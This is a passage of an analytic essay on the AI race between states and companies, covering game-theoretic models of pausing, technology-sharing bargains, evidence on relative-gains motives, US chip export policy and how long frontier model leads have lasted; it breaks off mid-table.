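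A lead creates a different problem. If the frontrunner is ahead by 0.2, it has a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It should pause whatever the laggard does if *C* is above 0.70, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard should pause only if *C* is above 1.57, so it races alone when *C* is between those values. At a *C* of 1, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 44% and creates a 6.6% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner had paused.

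A pause looks like a small sacrifice in the model partly because it only delays the benefits of superintelligence, which one side still reaches afterward. If both sides instead agreed never to build superintelligence, and each got 0 as a result, a state would prefer to keep the agreement only if it put *C* above 5.67. A temporary pause is therefore much easier to justify in this model than a permanent ban.

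Concern about relative gains can also upset the pause. *W* already accounts for some of the hostility between the two states, but a state might mind its rival's success even more than *W* reflects. If the states are level and *C* is 1, an extra weight *r* of only 0.09 is enough to make a state race against a rival that pauses. If *C* is 3, *r* must be 0.47. States just above the threshold for cooperation could therefore easily fall back below it.

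### Why models from RAND are less hopeful

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a similar choice for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each develop AGI either at a normal pace or faster with fewer precautions. The first to succeed gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a careful country facing a faster one has only a chance of *x*. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

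*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a faster one. If both countries are careful, each expects 60. Speeding up alone raises a country's expected value to 76, minus the cost *c*. If *c* is 10, speeding up alone is worth 66, so both countries speed up and each expects only 50. If *c* is 30, speeding up alone is worth only 46, so neither has a reason to speed up while the other is careful.

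The two countries may still end up racing. If one is already moving fast, the other gains 16 by doing the same, however large *c* is, because it bears *c* either way. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely even if its rival races. A large enough danger therefore leads both sides to pause in that model, but leads only to an assurance game in RAND's.

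The better assumption depends on what happens after someone wins. If the winner can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, only its precautions matter. But a reckless loser may still release its own AI, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. In that case, a careful state cannot protect itself by winning, which weakens the case for pausing alone but not for pausing together.

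The likelihood of catastrophe matters just as much. If cutting corners in the Roussel model still helped a racer as much but created a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the minimum cost *C* at which two level states could sustain a pause would rise from 0.76 to 4.28. A government that doubts the danger may therefore race even though it fully understands the logic.

The models' results also depend on whether the winner can use its lead to coerce the loser, which is Powell's condition about force in a new setting. If the winner cannot, coming second is less bad. In the RAND example with a *c* of 10, raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 leaves a gain of only 4 from speeding up, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

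Abraham and colleagues find another reason for restraint in a version with several rounds, in which countries also earn something from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. With a *c* of 10, a country that speeds up alone gains 6 when AGI arrives. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, two careful countries will stay careful as long as each earns at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 6. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is very close, even if they don't change their minds about the danger.

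A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a more hostile game in which the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repetition, which supported cooperation in Axelrod's work. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Restraint is therefore possible in the model if both states have enough to fear from the technology itself.

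### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

A common limit can leave the laggard stuck in second place. One remedy is for the leader to share some of its technology if the laggard gives up the dangerous part of the race. Stafford and Trager (*The IAEA Solution*, 2022) take this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that promise not to seek nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other factors also kept the number low, including promises of protection from nuclear-armed allies.

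Neither side could rely on payments in place of shared technology. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid every year while its lead grew, the laggard would eventually fall too far behind to threaten a return to the race, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

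Stafford and Trager find that when preeminence is very valuable, a bargain may be possible only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead may see no need for a deal when the laggard is too weak to threaten it.

The earlier case in which the laggard races alone shows how much a bargain could achieve. With the frontrunner ahead by 0.2 and a *C* of 1, the laggard gains only 0.04 by racing, while the frontrunner loses 0.23. If shared technology is worth 0.04 or more to the laggard, it will agree to pause. If both sides have an *r* of 0.5, the technology must be worth at least 0.16 to the laggard, and the frontrunner would share technology worth up to 0.51 to the laggard. The two sides again have nothing to bargain over only when *r* is 1.

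This calculation assumes that sharing the technology harms the leader only through the laggard's gain, and does not help the laggard build superintelligence. The second assumption is doubtful. Critics of the nuclear treaty have long worried that help with civilian nuclear technology spreads knowledge useful for weapons, and the problem is probably worse in AI, where the same system can design medicines and write better AI software. The leader could share finished products, such as medical discoveries, more safely than the methods behind them, but this would do less to keep the laggard close behind.

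Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if broader agreements fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would know more about controlling it. Such research would make a race less deadly but might also make it more tempting. In the Roussel model, cutting a racer's risk from 15% to 5% can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing safety research is still clearly worthwhile if the states are going to race anyway, but if they are close to agreeing on a pause, it would be better to combine the research with a limit.

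### Promises not to use a lead

Another remedy is for the leading state to keep its lead but make it less frightening to rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", although it would not require the United States to slow its AI development. As with B in the earlier two-period example, such a promise is hard to believe because the United States could gain by breaking it.

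A state can sometimes prove its intentions by making a sacrifice that a less sincere state would avoid, but a sacrifice made in advance does not work here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to the leader, and that an aggressive leader also expects to gain 100 by using its AI against others. A peaceful leader would give up as much as 50 to win its rivals' trust, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 150. Rivals could not tell them apart, because the aggressive leader would match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make.

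A deposit works better because the leader loses it only by breaking its promise. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100, and it might have to be much larger if AI greatly increased wealth. Public promises have a similar weakness, because a state that dominates all others may no longer care if breaking a promise damages its reputation. Intentions can also change, since a new president might want to use a lead that the previous one had promised not to use.

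Patell and Guest also consider making abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and rivals would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret system without this safeguard.

However, rivals may not need complete reassurance. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive lead, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. China would see a 12.5% chance of facing that threat. If signals lowered only the last probability, to 25%, the overall chance would halve to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might achieve this. A limit that stops a decisive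 lead from developing seems more dependable than a promise not to use one, but promises could still help while the two sides negotiate.

### If states disagree about the danger

These arguments for restraint all depend on how governments judge the danger, and two governments may judge it very differently. Suppose two evenly matched states both put *C* at 3, but one thinks a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks 5%. In the Roussel model, the first would pause whatever its rival did. The second expects 0.54 from racing against a state that pauses, compared with 0.5 from a joint pause, so it races. The more worried state gives up most of its chance of winning and still faces the danger it feared. Rendall and colleagues warn that even responsible governments are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

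Supporters of restraint can reply that the two sides do not have to agree on how large the risk is. If a catastrophe is 30 times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states in this model would both prefer a joint pause to racing alone at any risk of 1% or more. If they trusted each other, both could keep the agreement even if one put the risk at 1% and the other at 15%. Disagreement prevents restraint only when at least one state thinks the danger is too small to justify it. This reply is good if governments take the possibility of extinction seriously, but weaker if they expect a damaging accident from which they could recover.

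Perceptions can also change. Roussel and colleagues cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up, as evidence that governments had begun to worry more. However, signing a declaration is easy, and a government can fund a safety institute and still race. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

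## Evidence on whether states and managers seek relative gains

The evidence does not support the assumption that states give relative gains heavy weight and companies give them almost none. States have often kept trading with countries they feared, and in experiments a large minority of managers and business students gave up profit to beat a competitor. The assumption matters because it is the basis for hoping that companies can accept a limit that states cannot.

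### American policy toward Japan

In the late 1980s Japan was an American ally, but its companies were catching up with or passing American ones in several advanced industries. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno examined how the US government responded in the fighter aircraft, satellite and high-definition television industries.

The aircraft was the FS-X, which the two governments agreed in June 1988 to develop together. Opposition in the United States then forced the new Bush administration to delay its final decision until March 1989, just before Japan had to start awarding contracts (Dunn and Brooks, 1989, *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal*). Critics feared that the project would help Japan build an aircraft industry to rival America's. Chinworth, writing about defence ties between the two countries, records the broader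 accusation that Japan turned technology from American weapons into commercial products. The administration went ahead after obtaining better terms, including about 40% of the production work for American companies and limits on Japan's access to flight-control software.

The United States threatened trade sanctions until Japan agreed in 1990 to let foreign companies compete for most of the Japanese government's satellite orders. American electronics companies asked for large subsidies to catch up with Japan in high-definition television. Some officials shared their alarm, but the administration refused because it opposed industrial policy.

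Mastanduno found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in US policymaking, a conclusion that Yeung and Quek (2022) cite in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*. Concern about relative gains changed the outcome in aircraft and satellites, but in television a belief about the proper role of government outweighed it. The fighter deal also fits Fearon's view that states can often bargain over unequal gains, since the United States asked for a larger share rather than rejecting an arrangement that seemed to favour Japan.

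Liberman (1996) argues in *Trading with the Enemy* that earlier studies of relative gains confused two motives. A government may resist a partner's gain because it fears for its security, or because it wants the industry's jobs and profits for itself. The second motive is a desire for absolute gains, even though it leads to the same behavior. Japan was an ally and few Americans expected to fight it, so the desire for jobs and profits probably explains a good part of the FS-X dispute.

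### Trade between rivals and enemies

Liberman's own cases are a harder test, because each trading partner was becoming a military threat. Britain traded with Germany before the First World War, and the United States traded with Japan before the Second. Liberman concludes that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. Alliances can shift, so a state cannot count on becoming safer by trading less with one rival. An economic quarrel may also make that rival more dangerous. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

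*Sleeping with the Enemy*, a study of seven pairs of states since 1870, finds that in most cases even war had no significant effect on trade between them. Seven pairs are too few to settle the matter, and there is contrary evidence. Yeung and Quek cite research by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, who found freer trade within military alliances than across them, which suggests that governments do consider what a partner might do with its new wealth.

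*Trade in War*, a book on commerce between enemies, offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that states at war decide product by product whether to trade with the enemy. They stop selling a product when the enemy could quickly turn it into military strength and the lost revenue would be small, and otherwise they tend to keep selling. The relative-gains weight *r* would then be high for some goods and close to 0 for others, even between the same two states.

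For AI, whether this reasoning favours selling chips depends largely on how soon a government expects the sale to affect the balance of power. It does if a shipment would take a decade to make a military difference. The case for selling is weaker if AGI is two years away and would decide the contest, because the chips would affect the balance sooner and revenue in later years would count for less.

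These cases are only moderately reassuring about AI restraint. Liberman's argument depends on there being several great powers, but in AI the United States and China are close to being the only two competitors. Ordinary trade also changes the balance between two countries gradually, so either can stop if it becomes worried. A state that paused its most advanced AI work might lose more ground before it could react.

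### How voters judge a partner's gain

Governments that care about relative gains may be responding to voters who do. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) examined how much individuals mind a foreign country's gain. According to Yeung and Quek, Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner. Rousseau randomly assigned each person Russia, China, Japan or Canada as the partner.

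People were more willing to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Military danger alone does not explain this, since Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. The respondents seem to have cared at least as much about economic competition. Rousseau concludes that the importance of relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. But Yeung and Quek point out that the experiment varied the partner and not the size of the gains, so it cannot show how much support a deal loses when the gains are unequal.

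In December 2013, Mutz and Kim showed each of 2,350 Americans a trade policy that would have one of three effects: the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the reverse, or both countries gained (*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, 2017). When the United States gained, average support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the partner gained (2.78) or lost (2.74). On these averages, Americans had an *r* of about 0.

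Two groups with opposite preferences cancelled each other out in the averages. People who scored below the median on a measure of liking for social hierarchy preferred the policy that helped both countries, while those above it preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who had earlier described trade as helping one country at another's expense also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. However, respondents thought that the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, although the American gain was the same. Some of those who seemed to want the partner to lose may only have doubted that both countries could gain.

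Yeung and Quek suspect that the average was also flat because some respondents wanted the United States to come out ahead but disliked putting foreigners out of work. In August 2018, during the trade war with China, they ran an experiment with 1,733 Americans that separated the two feelings. Some respondents read about a plan to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries. When they also learned that Chinese citizens would gain more than Americans, average support fell from 4.4 to 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the other country was unnamed, support fell by only 0.3, a drop that could be due to chance.

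Other respondents read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. Support for the limits fell when the foreign losses were larger, by 0.6 if the foreigners were Chinese and by 0.8 if they came from the unnamed country. A person who cared only about relative gains would have supported the limits more when foreigners lost more.

So people minded China's larger gain, but average support still stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Most would probably accept a somewhat unequal deal.

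*How Much Is One American Worth*, a later study by Mutz and Lee, compares Americans with Canadians and finds that people favour their own country more strongly when they see trade as a competition. According to Political Science Now's summary of the study, *In New APSR Article, Political Scientists Ask*, about ten new foreign jobs made up for the loss of one job at home for Canadians, but no number did for Americans. The Canadian result corresponds to an *r* of about −0.1, or slight goodwill, in the formula "own payoff minus *r* times the rival's payoff".

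These surveys are weak evidence of how officials would negotiate over AI, because the respondents had no security briefings and no reason to think that jobs abroad could threaten them. They suggest that politicians can raise or lower public concern by how they describe a deal. Voters who hear that AI is a race against China may object to a limit that they would accept if they heard that it prevented accidents.

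### Managers who give up profit to beat a competitor

Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, gave a pricing decision to 1,016 people, most of them MBA students with work experience. Each played a marketing manager choosing between a low price for a new product, which would earn the company $40 million over five years, and a high price, which would earn it $80 million. Some subjects received no information about competitors. In the "harm" version, the low price would also cause the main competitor a heavy loss. In the "beat" version, the competitor would make money either way, but if the subject chose the high price, the competitor would earn more than the subject's company.

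| Version | Low price: own and rival's profit ($ million) | High price: own and rival's profit ($ million) | Subjects who chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information on rival | 40, not given | 80, not given | 14% |
| Harm | 40, −100 | 80, 40 | 34% |
| Beat | 40, 20 | 80, 160 | 60% |

In both versions with a rival, the low price costs the company 40 and the rival 140. Under the formula, a manager should choose it if *r* is above 40/140, or about 0.29, so the share of low prices should be the same in both. The gap between 34% and 60% could mean that some people care about being ahead and not just about the size of the difference. But when Armstrong and Collopy extended the forecasts to 20 years, the order reversed, with 45% choosing the low price in the harm version and 30% in the beat version, which they could not explain. Averaged over the two time spans, the shares were 40%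 in the harm version and 45% in the beat version, compared with 13% among subjects who knew nothing about the rival. Information about the rival changed the decision of roughly three people in ten.

Managers might sacrifice profits to ruin a competitor because they expect to earn more later. To test this, Armstrong and Collopy asked subjects to judge past results. Subjects had to keep one of two division heads, one of whom had earned less but done better against the competition. Both divisions had cost the same and would now sell for almost the same price, so the lower profits had brought no later financial gain. Even so, 43% of 167 subjects kept the less profitable manager. The share choosing the less profitable option was higher among subjects with more business education, rising from 38% among new students to 55% among those who had taken courses in strategic planning. One subject with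 a background in the field wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

Armstrong and Collopy also describe an older experiment by Messick and Thorngate that is closer to the problem of restraint. Two players each got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 2 and the other got 1. This is an assurance game, and a player with an *r* of 0 should cooperate if the other is at least 40% likely to cooperate. When players saw only their own earnings, about a third chose to compete. When they also saw the other player's earnings, most competed, and in the last 20 rounds almost 90% of their choices were competitive.

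A player would need an *r* above 0.86 to compete against someone who was certain to cooperate, and it is unlikely that nearly everyone cared that much about relative gains. It is more plausible that players cared less but also distrusted each other. At an *r* of 0.5, a player should cooperate only if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate, and once a few players start competing, the others do best to compete too. AI developers also see each other's scores, because public benchmarks rank their models soon after release. An agreement on restraint requires companies to share some information, but it may hold better if they inspect each other's compliance without drawing more attention to who is ahead.

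None of this shows that such behaviour persists in a real company, so Armstrong and Collopy studied 20 large American corporations whose executives had explained their pricing goals to an economist around 1950. They rated each company from 1 (aimed only at high profits) to 11 (aimed only to increase market share). Companies with higher ratings earned lower returns between 1947 and 1955 (a correlation of −0.43) and in each of the next three nine-year periods. All four companies that pursued only profit had survived to 1994, while four of the six that pursued only market share had failed.

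The field study is weaker evidence than the experiments. The correlation was strongest, at −0.54, in the nine years before 1947. Armstrong and Collopy take this as evidence that a recent slump had not pushed companies into pursuing market share. But it could also mean that some lasting difference between the companies explains both their goals and their returns. Industry is an obvious candidate because the profit-seekers included DuPont and General Electric, while the market-share seekers included a supermarket chain and a meatpacker.

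Armstrong and Green reviewed newer evidence in 2007 and again concluded that such goals reduce profits. They noted that managers and business schools had paid little attention to the evidence. Vaclavik extended the field study and still found harm after four decades, but acknowledged that the result had yet to be tested with controls for other factors.

If companies that try to beat their rivals do fail more often, competition should gradually remove them. This would take decades in the industries Armstrong and Collopy studied, which may be too slow to affect a race to AGI. The experiments also don't show how managers would act if beating a rival put their own lives at risk. A person who would give up $40 million of an imaginary company's money might still agree to slow down to avoid a catastrophe.

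### Pay that depends on a rival's performance

A company can use pay to make its executives give weight to relative gains, even if they would not do so otherwise. Boards often want to reward skill rather than luck. An industry boom raises every company's profits, so a board may pay its executives for doing better than similar companies. A common method ties the number of shares an executive receives to how the company's shareholder return ranks within a chosen group.

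Suppose a bonus is 1% of the company's own profit minus *w* times a rival's profit. An executive who wants the largest bonus will act as though *r* equaled *w*. In the beat version above, an executive who received 1% of the company's profit would earn $400,000 by choosing the low price and $800,000 by choosing the high one. If the bonus were instead 1% of the amount by which the company beat its rival, the executive would earn $200,000 from the low price and nothing from the high one. The executive would then choose the low price, which would cost the shareholders $40 million.

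Executives have less reason to hurt a rival when their bonus compares the company with a larger group, for the same reason that the number of states matters in Snidal's model. If the bonus uses the average of ten rivals and the low price hurts only one of them, that rival's loss of 140 lowers the average by 14, which is less than the 40 the company gives up, so the executive chooses the high price. With three rivals, the average falls by about 47, and the low price is again the better choice. A bonus that compared one frontier developer with two or three others would therefore encourage its executives to harm them.

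Ownership can have the opposite effect. A company that owns 10% of a competitor gains a tenth of whatever the competitor earns, which amounts to an *r* of −0.1. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit somewhat when it does well. Executives who hold shares only in their own company have no direct reason to mind a rival's profit, but they may come to mind it if investors value AI companies mainly by who is ahead. A state cannot remove its reasons for fearing a rival as easily as a board can rewrite a bonus contract.

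### American chip exports to China

Sales of advanced AI chips to China are a test of state motives because they earn money for American companies but can help China catch up. Until 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. That September, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, announced that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

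When the United States sought only a fixed lead over China, China's gains stopped mattering once that lead was safe, just as a gap of up to two units did no harm in the earlier two-period example. Once it sought the largest possible lead, every Chinese gain mattered, however far ahead the United States already was. American companies lost sales as a result, so the government gave up an absolute gain for a relative one, much like the subjects who chose the low price. But Sullivan justified the change by the importance of the technologies, so the government may have become more afraid of a smaller lead without caring about rank for its own sake.

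The government later reversed part of this policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, and Chinese customers could buy no more than half as many as American customers did. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

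Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip costs 10 to make and sells for 30, and that the Chinese buyer gets 70 worth of use from it. The United States gains 20 and China gains 40. A government that allows the sale has an *r* below 0.5, and one that forbids it has an *r* above 0.5. If Nvidia pays a 25% fee of 7.5 out of the 30, the United States still gains 20, because the money only moves from a company to the government. If the buyer pays the fee on top of the price, the American gain rises to 27.5 and the Chinese gain falls to 32.5, and a government with an *r* of up to about 0.85 would allow the sale. So Chinese buyers must pay part of the fee for it to make the sale more acceptable to a government that minds China's gain.

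The limit on volume is better evidence of relative-gains thinking. A government that cared only about revenue would have no reason to tie China's purchases to America's, except perhaps to protect the supply of chips at home. The January rule also allowed older chips and withheld newer ones, which was closer to the pre-2022 policy of keeping a fixed lead than to seeking the largest possible one.

Even so, *r* cannot be inferred from the ban or the sales alone. Supporters of the sales argue that selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on those chips and slows the growth of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. If they are right, even a government that cared a great deal about its lead would sell. China's conduct suggests that its leaders take this argument seriously. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington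 had approved, although the companies wanted it. China, too, was willing to give up an immediate gain to improve its later position.

Chip controls are also weak evidence of whether a government would limit its own AI development, because they slow only the rival. A state with a high *r* can support them and race at the same time. The H200 decision does suggest that the United States will accept a smaller lead in return for something it values, in this case revenue and possibly influence over China's chip industry. The government could also stop approving sales whenever it chose. A shared slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the United States would have to slow its own companies and trust that China was doing the same.

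## Evidence on whether a lead in AI lasts

The belief in an all-or-nothing AGI prize assumes that a company which gets far enough ahead will stay ahead. That has not happened so far. Since the start of 2025, no frontier developer has had the most capable public model for much longer than seven months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. But people did most of the research behind those models. If AI takes over that work, a lead of the same length could be a much larger advantage.

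### How often first place changes

Models soon reach near-perfect scores on most benchmarks (standard tests), so no single benchmark shows who led over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a scale of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

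In data Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, the leading company changed five times after January 2025. Google overtook OpenAI in March 2025, lost the lead 16 days later, regained it in November and lost it again after 23 days. OpenAI then led for six months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some of these changes may be noise. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's best model 161.7, but each score could be off by about three points.

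Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate Intelligence Index. The table lists some of its leaders in 2026. The first two entries come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and the article *Gemini Takes the Lead*, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis's own reports.

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
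| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google |
| June and July | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (tied) | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

Claude Fable 5's small lead shrank from four points to one within six weeks, while the number of companies with a model above 50 points rose from two to six (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

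Google's position changed most. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among AI companies, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. At the end of that month, its Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra, 23 points above Google's previous full-size model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Google ranked first (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Less than three weeks after that, Anthropic and OpenAI both ranked ahead of it again (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

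A company can therefore fall well behind and recover, which supports the view that coming second is less dangerous for a company than for a state. However, Google kept its data centres and researchers working while it was behind. A company that had stopped training might not have recovered in eight weeks, so Google's recovery does not show that a company could pause without losing much ground.

Who leads also depends on the test. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they thought it was bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

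### How far behind the followers are

Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on its index, since January.

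Those two figures describe the same gap but give quite different impressions of it. The record has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

The gap is hard to measure partly because each side's best score rises in jumps, as companies release new models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored between the record-holders of early February and early March. Its lag was a little over five months measured from the weaker of those two models, and a little over four measured from the better one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends comparing smooth trends drawn through each side's scores instead.

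Estimates of the lag on particular skills are similar or somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the leading models by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for a later model on cyber tasks in October, and about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test.

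Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reached a much stronger conclusion, that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. But on Epoch's scale, 2.7% of the record at the time would be about four points, or nearly four months of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI capability in equal units the way a thermometer measures temperature, so the lag in months is probably easier to interpret than a gap in points or per cent.

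Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, which widened the gap between open-weight and other models from 3 points to 12. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also finds closed models more reliable in use than open ones with similar scores. The true lag is likely to be longer than four months, though these figures don't suggest that it is several years.

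### Why followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies that spend so much less could stay close to the leaders.

Companies behind the leader benefit as researchers find better algorithms and data, because they then need less computing power to match an earlier model. Epoch AI estimates this gain by comparing the capabilities of frontier models with the computing power used to train them, and attributing to software any improvement that the extra computing power does not explain. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about 15 months. If the computing power required halves every eight months, as an older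 estimate found, it would take 27 months.

The observed lags are much shorter than either figure, so the followers must have other help or the leaders must be spending only part of their computing power on any one model, and probably both.

Followers can catch up partly by learning from leaders. Companies publish some of their methods, researchers take what they know to new jobs, and a breakthrough shows other companies what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch guesses that DeepSeek's version took about a tenth as much computing power as o1. But leaders learn from followers too. They can read what DeepSeek publishes and can pay junior researchers roughly twice as much. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three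 months to train a model with it.

Followers can also put many questions to a rival's better model and train their own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation can work well, but less so when the model being trained is very small. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against 72% for R1 itself, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

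Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps a company catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because those outputs are only as good as the leader's public model. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that Chinese companies that depend on distillation might slow down if American companies did. The essay describes this as speculation, and nobody has measured how much a model like Kimi K3 depends on the outputs of American models.

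### What could make leads longer

A leader could cut off that supply by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers. Google at first gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon. Withholding a model would also make published rankings understate the lead, because evaluators can't rank a model they can't test. A company can't give up a model's revenue for long, but a government could withhold a model for as long as it was willing to cover the cost.

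More computing power would also help the leader, even though software now matters so much, because finding new ideas takes computing power too. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. A follower with few chips can copy the leader's ideas more easily than its data centres, but will test fewer ideas of its own.

Chinese open-weight developers may also run short of money. Interconnects expected them to start having trouble raising funds in late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later.

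The most important possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. A company with the best model and the most chips could then run the most and the best artificial researchers. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher now. But overall progress speeds up less than engineering does. If engineering takes half of the time and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, goes no faster, then making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.23 times as fast.

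### Three months that are worth a year

A lead can grow in research progress even if it stays the same length in calendar time. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its follower when it builds an AI that makes its research four times as fast. The follower builds the same AI three months later. By then the leader has made 3 × 4 = 12 months of further progress, measured at the original pace.

If the follower's research now speeds up fourfold too, the follower will reach each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. The lead is still three months, but the gap in capability has grown from three months of ordinary progress to twelve. At the ordinary rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's scale, that is an increase from 3.5 points to 14.

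The follower may not speed up as much, because it has fewer chips to run its artificial researchers on. The table shows the situation a year after it builds the AI, when the leader has made 60 months of ordinary progress beyond it.

| Speed of the follower's research | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Lag by the calendar |
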